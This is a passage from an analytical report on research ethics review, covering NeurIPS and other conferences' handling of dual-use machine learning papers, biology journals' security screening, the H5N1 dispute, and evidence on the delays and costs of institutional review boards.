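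They agreed less on whether the authors had dealt with the problem. For 82 percent of the papers, at least one ethics reviewer said the authors had not acknowledged the issue, and for 43 percent of those papers, the other reviewer said the authors had acknowledged it adequately. If the two reviewers agreed on every other paper, they agreed on about 65 percent of papers overall, with a kappa of about 0.23.

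However, the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Both reviewers saw no issue in 35 percent of papers, so at most 65 percent had an issue that either reviewer recognised. Yet in 82 percent, at least one reviewer said the authors had failed to acknowledge an issue. For at least 17 percent of papers, then, a reviewer reported this failure even though neither reviewer believed there was an issue. The form may have been confusing, or reviewers may have ticked the box to mean only that the paper did not discuss ethics. Either way, some of the disagreement may come from how reviewers read the question rather than how they judged the papers.

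Some of the disagreement may also come from how much each reviewer read. NeurIPS did not require ethics reviewers to read whole papers, but Bengio and colleagues found that it was hard to judge the authors' reflection on ethics without doing so, and that reading them in full was burdensome in the time available. If one reviewer reads everything and the other reads only the passages cited in the checklist, they are judging different material. Bengio and colleagues did not expect perfect agreement, but thought that better guidance on what counts as an ethical issue could help.

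### From consent forms to misuse

Ethics reviewers with the right knowledge might readily agree about the worst cases of misuse, even though trained boards cannot agree about a consent form. Consent forms and information sheets offer many small things to disagree about, and 48 of the 130 points in the herbal medicine exercise concerned those two documents. Whether a paper could help someone make a nerve agent depends much less on such details. Similarly, boards that quarrel over wording would presumably all reject another Tuskegee.

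Most cases will be less clear, and for those the IRB record probably overstates how often reviewers would agree. A board judges a detailed plan under criteria that have been in federal regulations for decades. A reviewer who considers misuse has to estimate the harm that future users might do, then weigh it against the benefits of publishing. Reviewers who make the same estimate can still disagree on the weighing, as the twelve committees did about enrolling babies by default.

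Reviewers may also be applying different definitions. One might use Kaffee and colleagues' definition and object to a method for predicting toxicity, while another uses the biologists' definition and clears it because the misuse is not direct enough. Neither would have made a mistake, so they would still disagree after reading more carefully.

Boards have trouble with the few questions of this type that they face. In some countries they can let researchers use health records without consent if the research is in the public interest. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* describes inconsistency between boards, and even within them, as one of the more glaring difficulties in applying this test. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, used AIDS research as an example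 when they asked whether anyone should expect consistent standards in a field whose norms are constantly changing. Machine learning changes faster, and its researchers agree less about which results to withhold.

The choice of reviewers adds to the difficulty. Of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021, 92 had expertise in discrimination, bias and fairness, and 47 in inappropriate applications and their impact. The list of specialties matched the areas of concern on the flagging form, and neither included misuse. Two fairness researchers might well agree that a paper on viral proteins looks harmless, but their agreement would be very weak evidence that it is.

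Nobody outside NeurIPS can check how well ethics reviewers agree on misuse, because the 2021 figures combine every type of concern. The organizers already have pairs of reviews and a stated area of concern for most flagged papers, so they would only need to add a category for misuse and publish the results for it separately.

Conferences could also keep a record of past decisions. Stark proposed decision repositories for IRBs, where boards and researchers could look up how others had handled similar studies. A hospital in Toronto has an internal one, and the University of Otago in New Zealand hosts a public one. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion* recommends summaries of decided cases, so that decisions stay consistent when members change.

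Conferences need a record of past cases more than IRBs do. They recruit volunteers each year, so they have the high turnover that Stark associates with inconsistent decisions, and NeurIPS makes an ethics review public only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree. Next year's reviewers of a voice-cloning paper will therefore mostly have to start from general principles. With summaries of twenty past cases, they could at least say which one the new paper resembles and explain any difference in how they treat it. But reviewers might also follow a bad early decision for years.

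## Choosing what to do with a paper that raises serious concerns

If two ethics reviewers agree that the voice-copying paper would help people commit fraud, the conference still has to decide what to do about it. The table lists its options short of rejection, from mildest to most forceful.

| Remedy | What it could mean for the voice-copying paper | What it can do against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Added discussion | The authors write a paragraph about fraud | Alerts people who might build defenses, but restrains nobody |
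| Changed data or experiments | The authors drop a demonstration that imitates a politician | Removes a harmful example, but the method still works |
| Disclosure to those affected | The authors warn banks that identify customers by voice | Works if the people warned can fix the weakness before publication |
| Redaction or managed access | The authors leave out key details, or release the model only to vetted users | Delays misuse until somebody rebuilds the system |
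| Conditional acceptance | The area chair checks that the authors have made the changes | Depends on the conditions |
| Rejection | The conference does not publish the paper | Denies the work prestige, but the authors can publish elsewhere |

The milder remedies suit problems with how the authors did their research. If a dataset contains photographs that people never agreed to share, the authors can replace it. When the concern is misuse, the result itself is often the danger. If a system could be used to commit fraud, adding a paragraph about that risk to the paper doesn't make the system less useful for fraud.

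Security researchers, who have the most experience with disclosure, tell a product's maker about a flaw and allow time for a repair before they publish. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted flexible rules even for this kind of disclosure, because some companies had broken agreements about timing and hardware takes years to fix. Disclosure also requires somebody who can fix the problem. A bank can stop identifying customers by voice, but nobody can make a similar fix for a grandparent who gets a fake call in a grandchild's voice.

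Managed access may suit machine learning better than most sciences, since authors can often publish an idea while holding back the trained model. Withholding the model causes only a short delay if a competent engineer can rebuild it from the paper, and conferences encourage authors to include enough detail to make this possible.

Ethics reviewers mostly choose the mildest remedy. Bengio and colleagues reported that in many cases in 2021 reviewers only wanted the authors to discuss the issue. Less often, they recommended new experiments, a different dataset or limits on distributing the code. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* covers 96 public reviews from that year, of which 64 recommended adding material to the paper and six recommended removing some. About half asked the authors to identify or discuss a problem, and about a quarter asked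 for steps to reduce the harm. Public reviews probably come mainly from accepted papers, so these figures may leave out the harshest reviews.

One of those reviewers acknowledged that people could misuse a type of image generator but saw no reason to block the paper, since the same concern applied to other generators. This reasoning is fair to the authors, who did not create the problem, but it excuses any risk that has become common, as does the ACL chairs' rule about current norms.

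### What happened to papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has published outcomes for only some years and tracks.

| Year and track | Papers that entered ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Rejected at least partly on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021, main | 265 flagged | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| 2021, datasets and benchmarks | 10 flagged | Not reported | 1 |
| 2022, datasets and benchmarks | 81 flagged, 31 with confirmed issues | Not reported | Not reported |

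In 2020, the conditions required some authors to discuss risks more clearly and others to remove problematic datasets, according to the chairs' report quoted in Computational Complexity. In 2021, the chairs rejected the main-track paper because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes by the deadline for final versions. So the decision depended on how quickly the authors could fix the problem as well as how serious it was.

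In the 2022 dataset track, Luccioni and colleagues rated two of the 31 confirmed issues as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the four severe cases and left the decision to the track's chairs. They did not report what the chairs decided. The NeurIPS ethics chairs published no outcomes for 2023.

There is no confirmed case of NeurIPS rejecting a paper because other people might misuse it. Some of the six rejections in the table may have been for that reason, but NeurIPS has not said. The other details suggest that few cases concerned misuse. The 2020 conditions dealt with discussion and datasets, and the concerns in the 2022 dataset track included consent, privacy, biometrics and web scraping. The 2021 chairs listed fake content and undisclosed attacks among the common issues, but they did not link these to the rejected paper or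 the eight conditional acceptances.

Other AI conferences look similar. In 2021, NAACL accepted seven papers conditionally, then later accepted six of them in full and rejected one. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of the conditions concerned human subjects, review boards and websites' terms of service. In 2023, the ICLR chairs reviewed 190 flagged papers and accepted five conditionally. They accepted the others after the authors clarified matters, or rejected them on technical grounds.

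These counts may understate the effect of a flag. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29 percent of flagged papers, compared with 20 percent overall. A committee that is worried about a borderline paper can reject it without mentioning ethics. But some reviewers flagged papers just because they disliked them, so many of these papers would probably have done badly anyway.

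### Who makes the decision

NeurIPS leaves the decision entirely to its program committee. The 2026 NeurIPS ethics chairs say the committee may, in rare situations, reject submissions that have "grossly violated" the Code of Ethics.

Earlier chairs preferred guidance to punishment. Luccioni and colleagues argued in 2022 that rigid protocols could burden authors unnecessarily because laws and ethical standards differ between countries. They also wanted norms that would teach people about harms and dual uses, and they opposed penalizing authors for important technical work.

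There is a good case for leaving the decision to the program committee, because its members can judge what a paper contributes and two ethics reviewers often disagree about whether a problem exists at all. But the committee's main job is to find impressive research, and making the copied voices in a voice-cloning paper more convincing makes the paper both more impressive to the committee and more useful to a fraudster.

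The "grossly violated" standard also fits misuse badly, because it concerns the authors' conduct. It would cover a team that secretly recorded patients, but the voice paper's team may have paid their volunteers, obtained consent and described the risks honestly. The danger comes from what strangers might do with the result. If ethics review is not a punishment, NeurIPS could in principle decline such a paper without blaming anyone, yet it reserves rejection for serious wrongdoing. In the past, it has invited authors to revise and resubmit, which makes sense when consent forms are missing, but no revision will help if the central finding is the problem.

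Security conferences divide power in much the same way. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences, along with review forms and their 20 interviews. Three of the four have ethics committees, while the fourth, CCS, leaves ethics review to the chairs of its subject tracks. Typically, one or two committee members read a flagged paper, question the authors through the submission system and make a recommendation to the program chairs, who then decide.

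The security conferences set a tougher standard for authors than NeurIPS does. They reserve the right to reject a paper if its authors have given "insufficient evidence" that they dealt with ethical and legal concerns, so the authors have to make the case for publication. At NeurIPS, someone has to find a gross violation before a paper can be rejected on ethical grounds.

The interviewees generally considered the right to reject papers essential, but wanted conferences to use it only after hearing from the authors. They distinguished between problems that authors can still fix, such as a failure to warn a software company, and harm already done to participants. Most thought a conference should refuse even very important results if the researchers obtained them unethically. One junior researcher disagreed, because publication lets many people work on a defense. That argument is stronger for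 dual-use research, where a paper can reveal a weakness that attackers might find anyway.

A few conferences have compromised by publishing the paper with a statement about the concerns. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM put a statement about the ethical controversy on the first page of the Encore paper on internet censorship. Prunkl and colleagues took the episode as a sign that a committee struggles to enforce norms its community has not agreed on. Among Hantke and colleagues' interviewees, some valued such statements for their openness and their warning to others, while one objected that they set a precedent and another that preprints circulate without them. The compromise is especially weak against misuse, because the full instructions are still published.

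An IRB rarely needs to reject a study outright, because it can withhold approval until the researchers make the changes it wants. A conference can also ask for changes, but authors need it only to endorse their work.

### How biology journals have screened for security risks

Biology journals have faced this problem for longer than AI conferences. They too receive finished work, most of it harmless, but a few papers might help someone make a weapon. After the anthrax letters of 2001, 32 editors, mostly in the United States, agreed on voluntary guidelines. In their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), they acknowledged that some information is too dangerous to publish, although "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". Editors were to consider changing or rejecting a paper if they thought its potential harm outweighed its benefit to society.

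They have almost never refused one. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected the available counts:

| Publisher | Manuscripts | Picked out for security concerns | Refused for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology, after the 2003 guidelines | 16,000 | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology submissions, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |

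Neither count shows how many papers authors altered. Rappert concluded that no formal civilian review since 2003 appeared to have finally judged that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits. Later publications describe the same pattern. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists controversial papers on the 1918 flu virus, two bird flu viruses and the synthesis of horsepox, all of which reviewers eventually cleared for publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors have usually asked for more detail on safety measures and often printed an editorial about the work's scientific value.

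At these two rates, NeurIPS reviewers would have picked out between four and eight of the 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025. Machine learning may well produce dangerous papers more or less often than biology, but the figures give an idea of how few papers a serious security screen might select.

The low counts could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that reviewers miss them, or that reviewers clear them too easily. Rappert reports some evidence that they are rare. The head of a major US funder of biodefense research reportedly said that, in recent decades, the National Institutes of Health had never decided in hindsight that funding or publishing one of its studies was improper. But a funder has little reason to look for its own mistakes.

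Journals also appear not to have looked hard for dual-use research. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7 percent had a written policy on dual use, and 5.8 percent had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two kinds of peer review.

Rappert thought the way journals weigh a paper also mattered. Reviewers assume that research is beneficial but expect someone to prove that it is risky, and biologists usually know little about what terrorists want or can do. Reviewers also judge one manuscript at a time. Most manuscripts add only a little to earlier work, so someone can nearly always argue that the danger was already public. All of this applies to machine learning too.

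### The H5N1 dispute

In late 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on genetic changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on dual-use research, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without certain details.

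The plan was to give the missing details only to people who needed them, such as scientists who monitor flu outbreaks. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that nobody had the authority to decide who those people were, since one group was Dutch and one of the journals was international. Under US policy since 1985, basic research had also been either open or classified, and the government could hardly classify work done in ordinary laboratories.

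In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing the papers in full, after some work on explaining them to the public. The advisory board met in March and reversed its recommendation, voting 12 to 6 on one of the papers. It said new information had made the research look less immediately useful for causing harm and more useful for public health. One member complained in a leaked letter that the board had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation more than conducting a rigorous analysis.

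The new information may have been a good reason to change course. Redaction was not necessarily wrong, but the dispute shows that it needs an organization to hold the details and choose who sees them. An AI conference has no such organization either, and its authors and readers come from many countries. A program chair who recommends managed access is in practice asking the authors or their employer to run it.

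That can work if the authors are willing. In 2013, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin consulted US government agencies and decided to withhold its genetic sequence until an antitoxin existed. The journal agreed to publish without it. Rappert gives this as a prominent example of researchers restricting their own work. The researchers also had a clear condition for releasing the sequence, whereas it would be harder to say when the public will be ready for the model in the voice paper.

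### Whether rejection achieves anything

The usual objection to rejecting a dangerous paper is that it will appear somewhere else, and it may already be online as a preprint. The best evidence comes from Nishi and colleagues, who looked for later versions of 1,857 flagged ICLR papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and confirmed 446. The authors had done nothing visible about the concern in 217 of these and had mainly changed the wording in another 153. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76, or 17 percent, for example by adding safety evaluations, removing people's identities or restricting access to data.

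ICLR turns down most flagged papers for technical reasons, so this is not quite a test of ethical rejection. Some of the flags were probably mistaken and called for no change. The study also could not count authors who gave up on a project because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect. But it clearly shows that many authors continue after a rejection without fixing the problem. In the review histories that Nishi and colleagues read, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

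Conditional acceptance makes better use of that bargaining position. All eight papers that NeurIPS conditionally accepted in 2021 got in, as did six of the seven at NAACL. The chairs presumably set conditions they thought the authors could meet, so the comparison makes conditional acceptance look more effective than it is. Still, accepting the voice paper on condition that its authors give the model only to vetted users could prevent more harm than rejecting it and having them release everything. The conference would have to check later that they had complied.

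If no condition of acceptance can make a paper safe, the case for rejecting it depends on the conference's prestige. Two of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees dismissed the worry that a rejected paper would be published elsewhere, saying that papers outside the top conferences have little impact and do little for academic careers. One suggested that lesser conferences might eventually adopt the same standards. A former program chair argued that if nobody is ever rejected for unethical behavior, people tempted to act unethically have no reason to stop.

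Rejecting a paper that is already public can do little to prevent its misuse, because a criminal can use a method wherever it appears. Rejection might discourage others from starting similar projects, since prestige matters to researchers, but the evidence for this is thin. One senior interviewee said that researchers could no longer do some of the questionable studies of 15 years ago, but review boards and changing attitudes may explain that just as well as rejections do. Deterrence is also likely to be weaker for company researchers, whose careers depend less on conference papers.

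Rejection can backfire too. Hantke and colleagues point out that if a conference suppresses a harmful experiment, another team may unknowingly repeat it. One interviewee had seen a leading security conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds, which does little to discourage such work. Nishi and colleagues would make it harder for authors to start afresh elsewhere by requiring them to tell the next conference confidentially about earlier flags and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer could then consider the concern without seeing the previous verdict.

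Ethics decisions can deter only researchers who know about them. Hantke and colleagues recommend publishing anonymized accounts of rejections on ethical grounds to show researchers where the limits are. NeurIPS has never explained what was wrong with the four papers it rejected on ethical grounds in 2020, so nobody planning a similar project could have learned from them.

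## Reviewing before the work is done or public

By the time a conference can turn down a dangerous paper, the researchers have built the system and may have posted the paper online. An earlier review could change the project. Reviewers might persuade the voice-copying team to add a hidden marker to every fake recording, or to work on something else. But a reviewer who sees only a plan has less to judge, and the researchers have to wait for an answer. Medicine has reviewed research in advance for half a century, which has produced plenty of evidence about these delays.

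### A paper's calendar at NeurIPS

Suppose the voice-copying team submitted its paper on the last possible day in 2026. The dates that NeurIPS set would have given it this schedule:

| Date | Days after the deadline | Event |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | 0 | Full papers are due |
| June 25 | 50 | Ordinary reviewers finish, having raised any ethics flags |
| July 6–20 | 61–75 | Ethics reviewers read flagged papers |
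| July 22 | 77 | Authors see their reviews |
| July 27 | 82 | Authors, reviewers and area chairs start their discussion |
| August 13 | 99 | The period for emergency ethics reviews ends |
| December 9 | 217 | The main conference opens in Atlanta and Paris |

Ethics reviewers therefore began reading the paper at least two months after the team had finished it. NeurIPS had warned in its call for volunteers that the first week of the two-week ethics review would overlap with ICML, so some reviewers were presumably reading papers while attending that conference.

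NeurIPS lets authors post preprints at any time, and it does not appear to have published how many of the 2026 submissions were already online by July 6. If the voice team posted its paper and code on the day of the deadline, anyone could have downloaded them for 61 days before an ethics reviewer looked at them. By then it would have been too late to require the team to release the model only to vetted users.

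A conference could forbid preprints until the ethics review is over. The ACL's conferences used to ban authors from posting them from a month before the deadline until the decision, to keep reviewing anonymous, but dropped the rule in 2024. A ban for ethical reasons would hold up thousands of harmless papers to delay a few dangerous ones. The conference could delay fewer papers by searching submissions for worrying topics on the day of the deadline and asking only those papers' authors to wait. That could give reviewers two months before a dangerous paper became public, but the system it describes would already exist.

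Researchers seem to think about misuse at roughly the right times. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, researchers in natural language processing who considered it did so mostly while choosing a project and while writing it up, and less after submission, when conference ethics review starts. Kaffee and colleagues also point out the main weakness of early review, which is that harms are often easier to identify once the software exists. For example, one drug-discovery program later generated designs for chemical weapons, but a panel reading the original proposal would probably have approved it.

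### What early review costs in medicine

The best-known account of the burden is Green, Lowery and colleagues' *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). It describes an observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which the researchers designed to qualify for expedited review. Getting the study through the clinics' boards took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per clinic. The median site took 286 days to approve it, and the slowest took 798. One board rejected the study as too risky. Most of the changes the boards requested were to the wording of consent forms.

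That was an extreme case, since dozens of boards reviewed one low-risk study. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) covers more ordinary reviews. It analyzes 807 clinical trials that boards at five University of California campuses approved in 2014. At three campuses, few trials needed three or more additional reviews, for instance of biological safety or of what Medicare would pay for, and the median approval time was 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials did, and the median was 85 days. Speed also varied by committee, with three of the 15 taking a median of 57 days over their part of the review, twice as long as the rest.

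The median total time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, while the boards were getting monthly feedback on their data. Caligiuri and colleagues regard this as striking evidence of what feedback can do. But they counted only trials that were both submitted and approved in 2014. A trial submitted in January could take eleven months and still count, while one submitted in late September had to be approved within about three. The data therefore excluded the slowest of the later trials, which alone would have lowered the median. The researchers also did not try to measure the quality of the faster reviews.

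Researchers often blame the board for delays that start elsewhere. Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues (2018), in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*, examined more than 8,000 applications at the San Diego campus. After a board approved a study, additional reviews held up its consent form for a median of 36 more days. Contract negotiations with companies also delayed the form, and researchers saw all of this as an "IRB delay". The board's office also caused some of the delay. Between 2013 and 2016, the number of applications per employee rose only slightly, from 69 to 72, but the median time staff took to prepare an application for the committee rose from 13 days to 25.

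They also found that studies that only observed people or analyzed existing records took longer to approve than trials of treatments. The researchers running these studies often didn't understand the requirements, and asked for an exemption or expedited review when they needed full review. Most machine learning researchers have never applied to a review board, so they would probably make the same mistakes.

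Much of the waiting, then, is for staff, paperwork and other offices, and a board can reduce it without rushing its review. The Medical College of Wisconsin tried this with "Real-Time IRB", in which researchers attend the board's meeting, revise their protocol while the board moves on to other business, and present it again the same day. In one case, a pharmacist on the board pointed out that the researchers' plan to disguise the study drug with a bag cover would not work because the drug came in a bottle. They agreed on a solution at the meeting, which could have taken weeks by letter.

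The average time to approval reportedly fell from 63 days to 18.8, a cut of 70 percent. Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* gives the starting figure as 70.6 days, and another account of the same experiment puts the overall reduction at 40 percent. All of these figures probably overstate the method's effect. According to the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment*, researchers had to nominate themselves, and they qualified only if a board had approved at least three of their recent protocols at the first meeting, with or without changes. Such researchers would have gotten approval faster than average under any system.

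Low-risk studies can move quickly even without this. At Washington University in St. Louis, the median time for expedited review was eight days in 2025 (WashU, 2026). Adding a stage tends to slow review down. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* reports that when several institutions introduced committees to check a study's scientific merit first, the median time that the ethics board itself took rose from 24 days to 30.

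### Whether single boards saved time

The US government expected to save time by having one board review each multisite study. In *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) had found that review of the same study by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. They found the evidence on IRB burdens otherwise too weak to support estimates of their size or to guide reform.

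Four years after the first mandate took effect, many institutions were still struggling with it. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop of people from 47 institutions, agencies and independent boards. Most hospitals and universities that relied on an outside board still required researchers to submit the study internally, and some then repeated nearly the whole review. They had reasons to check, since an institution remains responsible for research on its premises and needs to know whether it has the staff and equipment. Participants also thought that for minimal-risk studies, which most boards approve in under two weeks, arranging a single review could take more work than it saved. These were the opinions of invited experts, many from offices that the mandate had burdened, and the workshop did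 not measure how long any of this work took.

In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) followed an observational study of brain injuries through review in 18 countries, where no board rejected it. Centers that applied to a central board waited a median of 138 days for permission to start, compared with 50 days for centers that needed only their local board. The median was 98 days in countries where the central board's approval covered every hospital, and 189 days where other hospitals then had to repeat the full review locally. The countries had different laws and habits, so centralization may not have caused the whole gap.

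*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a case in which the first hospital took 11 months to get approval from a shared board, but later hospitals could join in about one month each. It also cites an analysis of industry trials in which shared boards reached decisions in a fifth of the time local boards took.

A shared board seems to save time when a study has many sites and those sites accept its decision. A machine learning project usually has one team and no sites, so it would go through the slow first approval without saving time on later ones.

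### Pearce and Tsan on the cost of delay

In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (May 2026), Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor at Western University in Canada, argues that ethics review kills far more people than it protects. Pearce reasons that boards and regulators fear the visible harm of a bad treatment more than the invisible harm of delaying a good one. A patient with a fatal disease has less to lose from an untested drug than a healthy board member imagines. Pearce would therefore let terminally ill patients decide how much risk to accept, and have the board inform them rather than decide for them. Independent monitors could still stop a trial that proved dangerous.

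Min-Fu Tsan replied in defense of the current system. As Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, summarizes the reply, Tsan made four claims:

- Pearce had provided no data showing that IRB review delays trials.
- The requirement for a single IRB had removed the delays that came from using many boards.
- Pearce's proposal rested on the "therapeutic misconception", the mistaken belief that a trial is a treatment chosen for the patient's benefit.
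- Terminally ill patients already had enough access to experimental drugs through the Right to Try Act of 2018.

Tsan was right about the data in the original article, which mainly concern how long drugs take to reach the market. Pearce cites economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of a law that made companies prove their drugs work, and a finding that rare-disease drugs reached China a median of 1,004 days after their US approval. Drug regulators or companies that were slow to apply caused those delays, so faster ethics review would not have shortened them much.

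Pearce's second article has better evidence, though two of its figures are weaker than they look. The first is a median of 784 days to open a site in a stroke trial, counted from the first submission to any regulatory authority, so it covers much more than ethics review. The second is a median of 216 days for a central board to approve a trauma trial. That trial enrolled injured patients who could not consent, and American rules require researchers to consult the local community before such a study, as Green and Goodman's workshop noted. The Real-Time IRB experiment supports Pearce more directly, because if a board can approve similar studies weeks sooner by inviting the researchers to its meeting, some of the usual wait protects nobody.

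The evidence favors Pearce on the single IRB. Pearce adds that the mandate never covered single-site studies or most industry-funded trials. Pearce also has the stronger argument about the Right to Try Act, which only a handful of patients use each year, while thousands get experimental drugs through an older program, Expanded Access.

The dispute over the therapeutic misconception is harder to settle. Pearce fairly objects that the term describes a mistake patients make, and that an author who calls trials uncertain has not made it. But Tsan also pointed out that companies design the trials and that a patient who enrolls may be assigned to the control group. Pearce accepts both points and answers that some chance of getting the drug is better than none. This is true only if the drug is more likely to help than to hurt, and most drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

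Pearce has shown that boards cause some avoidable delay. Neither side has a figure for how many lives review saves, so the claim that this delay causes more deaths than review prevents remains unproven.

Even if Pearce is right about medicine, the strongest part of the argument does not apply to dual-use research, because it depends on patients' right to risk their own lives. The people a fraudster might cheat with a cloned voice have not agreed to any risk, and the researchers cannot agree for them. Delay can still do harm, as it does in medicine. The same voice system might let patients who have lost their speech talk to their families, and review would make them wait longer for it.

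Pearce also draws on Operation Warp Speed, the American program that helped deliver COVID-19 vaccines within about ten months. Pearce says it succeeded mainly because the government paid for steps to run side by side and promised to buy the vaccines. A conference or funder could copy the parallel steps by having ethics reviewers work at the same time as technical reviewers instead of after them.

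### One estimate of lives lost

Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider made the most careful attempt to count deaths from delay. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments that enrolled about 17,200 patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. It found that aspirin together with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, greatly reduced deaths. British doctors could enroll a patient after a brief conversation, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled about 6,000 people and the United States about 400. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out the resulting calculation:

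19,633 patients per month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

(The rounded figures give a slightly higher total.) Each term rests on an assumption.

About 760,000 Americans went to hospital with heart attacks in 1987. To estimate how many patients per month could have had the treatment, Whitney and Schneider assumed that 31 percent were eligible. That figure comes from the mid-1990s, but it is a reasonable guess for 1987.

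**Fewer deaths.** This is the strongest number, because it comes from the trial itself. The plausible range is from 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

The eight-month delay is an estimate of the time the trial would have saved if the United States had enrolled 177 patients a month, as Britain did, instead of 12. This assumes that consent forms explain the entire difference, but several of the trial's leaders also worked in Britain, and its recruitment was exceptional. The 14 other countries together enrolled about 322 patients a month, or 23 each. If the United States had matched that average, the trial would have ended only about three weeks sooner, and the estimate would fall below 600 lives. That average is surely too low for such a large country. But if the United States had matched Britain's rate per head of population, the trial would have ended 20 months sooner, and the same formula would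 give more than 16,000 lives. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly the United States would have enrolled patients if consent forms had not slowed it down, which nobody can know.

By 1998, doctors were giving clot-dissolving drugs to about 76 percent of suitable patients, compared with at most 1 percent before ISIS-2. The trial doesn't deserve credit for the whole increase. A large Italian trial had already reported in 1986 that streptokinase saved lives, so some doctors would have changed their practice without ISIS-2.

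Hunter's first objection is that the delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which researchers should do whether or not a board makes them. On this view, the calculation counts the lives lost by upholding an ethical standard, which may be justified, and doesn't measure the effect of the time a committee spends on review. To estimate that effect, Hunter uses figures from New South Wales, where applications took an average of 77 days in 2012, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. With 77 days in the formula, the result would be 2,087 lives lost.

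That would still be a terrible toll for one review. But ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial of a treatment for a very common emergency, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledged. Delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths, so multiplying the ISIS-2 figure by the number of trials would not give the total deaths from delay.

Hunter also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait for approval, so the total amount of research hardly changes. This is less convincing, because if every study starts 77 days late, each new treatment reaches patients 77 days later, even though researchers may well complete as many studies per year as before.

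Stronger versions of the claim have spread anyway. In a review of a later book by Whitney, the blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands. That total cannot include ISIS-2, which had finished enrolling patients by then. Hunter reasonably concludes that review probably causes some deaths and that boards should remove any delay that doesn't improve their decisions.

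### Early review of computing research

Stanford University has tried the most developed version of early review for AI. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Ethics and Society Review*. It works alongside the IRB and covers what the Common Rule tells boards to leave out, namely risks to society. It has four steps:

1. Researchers who apply for a grant add a short statement on the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them.
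2. The grant program judges the proposals on merit and passes on those it wants to fund.
3. A panel of faculty members from different disciplines reads the statements. It can accept one as it stands or ask the researchers to revise it, sometimes over several rounds.
4. The program releases the money once the researchers have completed the process.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a grant program at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. The issues it raised most often included dual use, harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. By contrast, the NeurIPS flagging form has no entry for misuse. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project.

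If that 58 percent is accurate, the panel did something that conference reviewers almost never can. But few people answered, so the confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 percent. Respondents were also describing a process that their colleagues ran and their funding had depended on. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review, so the survey cannot show that any harm was avoided. It does suggest that researchers will tolerate early review if it is brief and tied to funding they want.

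The panel has influence because a Stanford researcher who ignores it loses the grant. The Zurich committee that reviewed the Reddit experiment had no such power over the researchers. However, a Stanford researcher who already has money from elsewhere can skip the panel's review.

Two other proposals come from computer security. Hantke and colleagues note a recurring complaint that ethical evaluation often happens only after the research is over. In 2024, some of them had suggested that security researchers register their studies in advance, as medical researchers do. Medicine's experience is encouraging on one point, because medical journals changed what researchers did before enrolling their first patient, even though the journals, like conferences, controlled only publication. A group of leading journals announced that from 2005 they would refuse to publish clinical trials that had not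 been registered at the start. Between May and October of that year, the main American registry grew from 13,153 trials to 22,714.

A conference could likewise announce, two years ahead, that papers on certain subjects must come with evidence of an ethics review from before the experiments began. Registration alone would not be enough, because nobody judges the registered plan. A public register would also advertise dangerous ideas before anybody had thought about safeguards. Machine learning researchers often find their result by trying many things quickly, so the paper they submit might differ greatly from the plan they registered.

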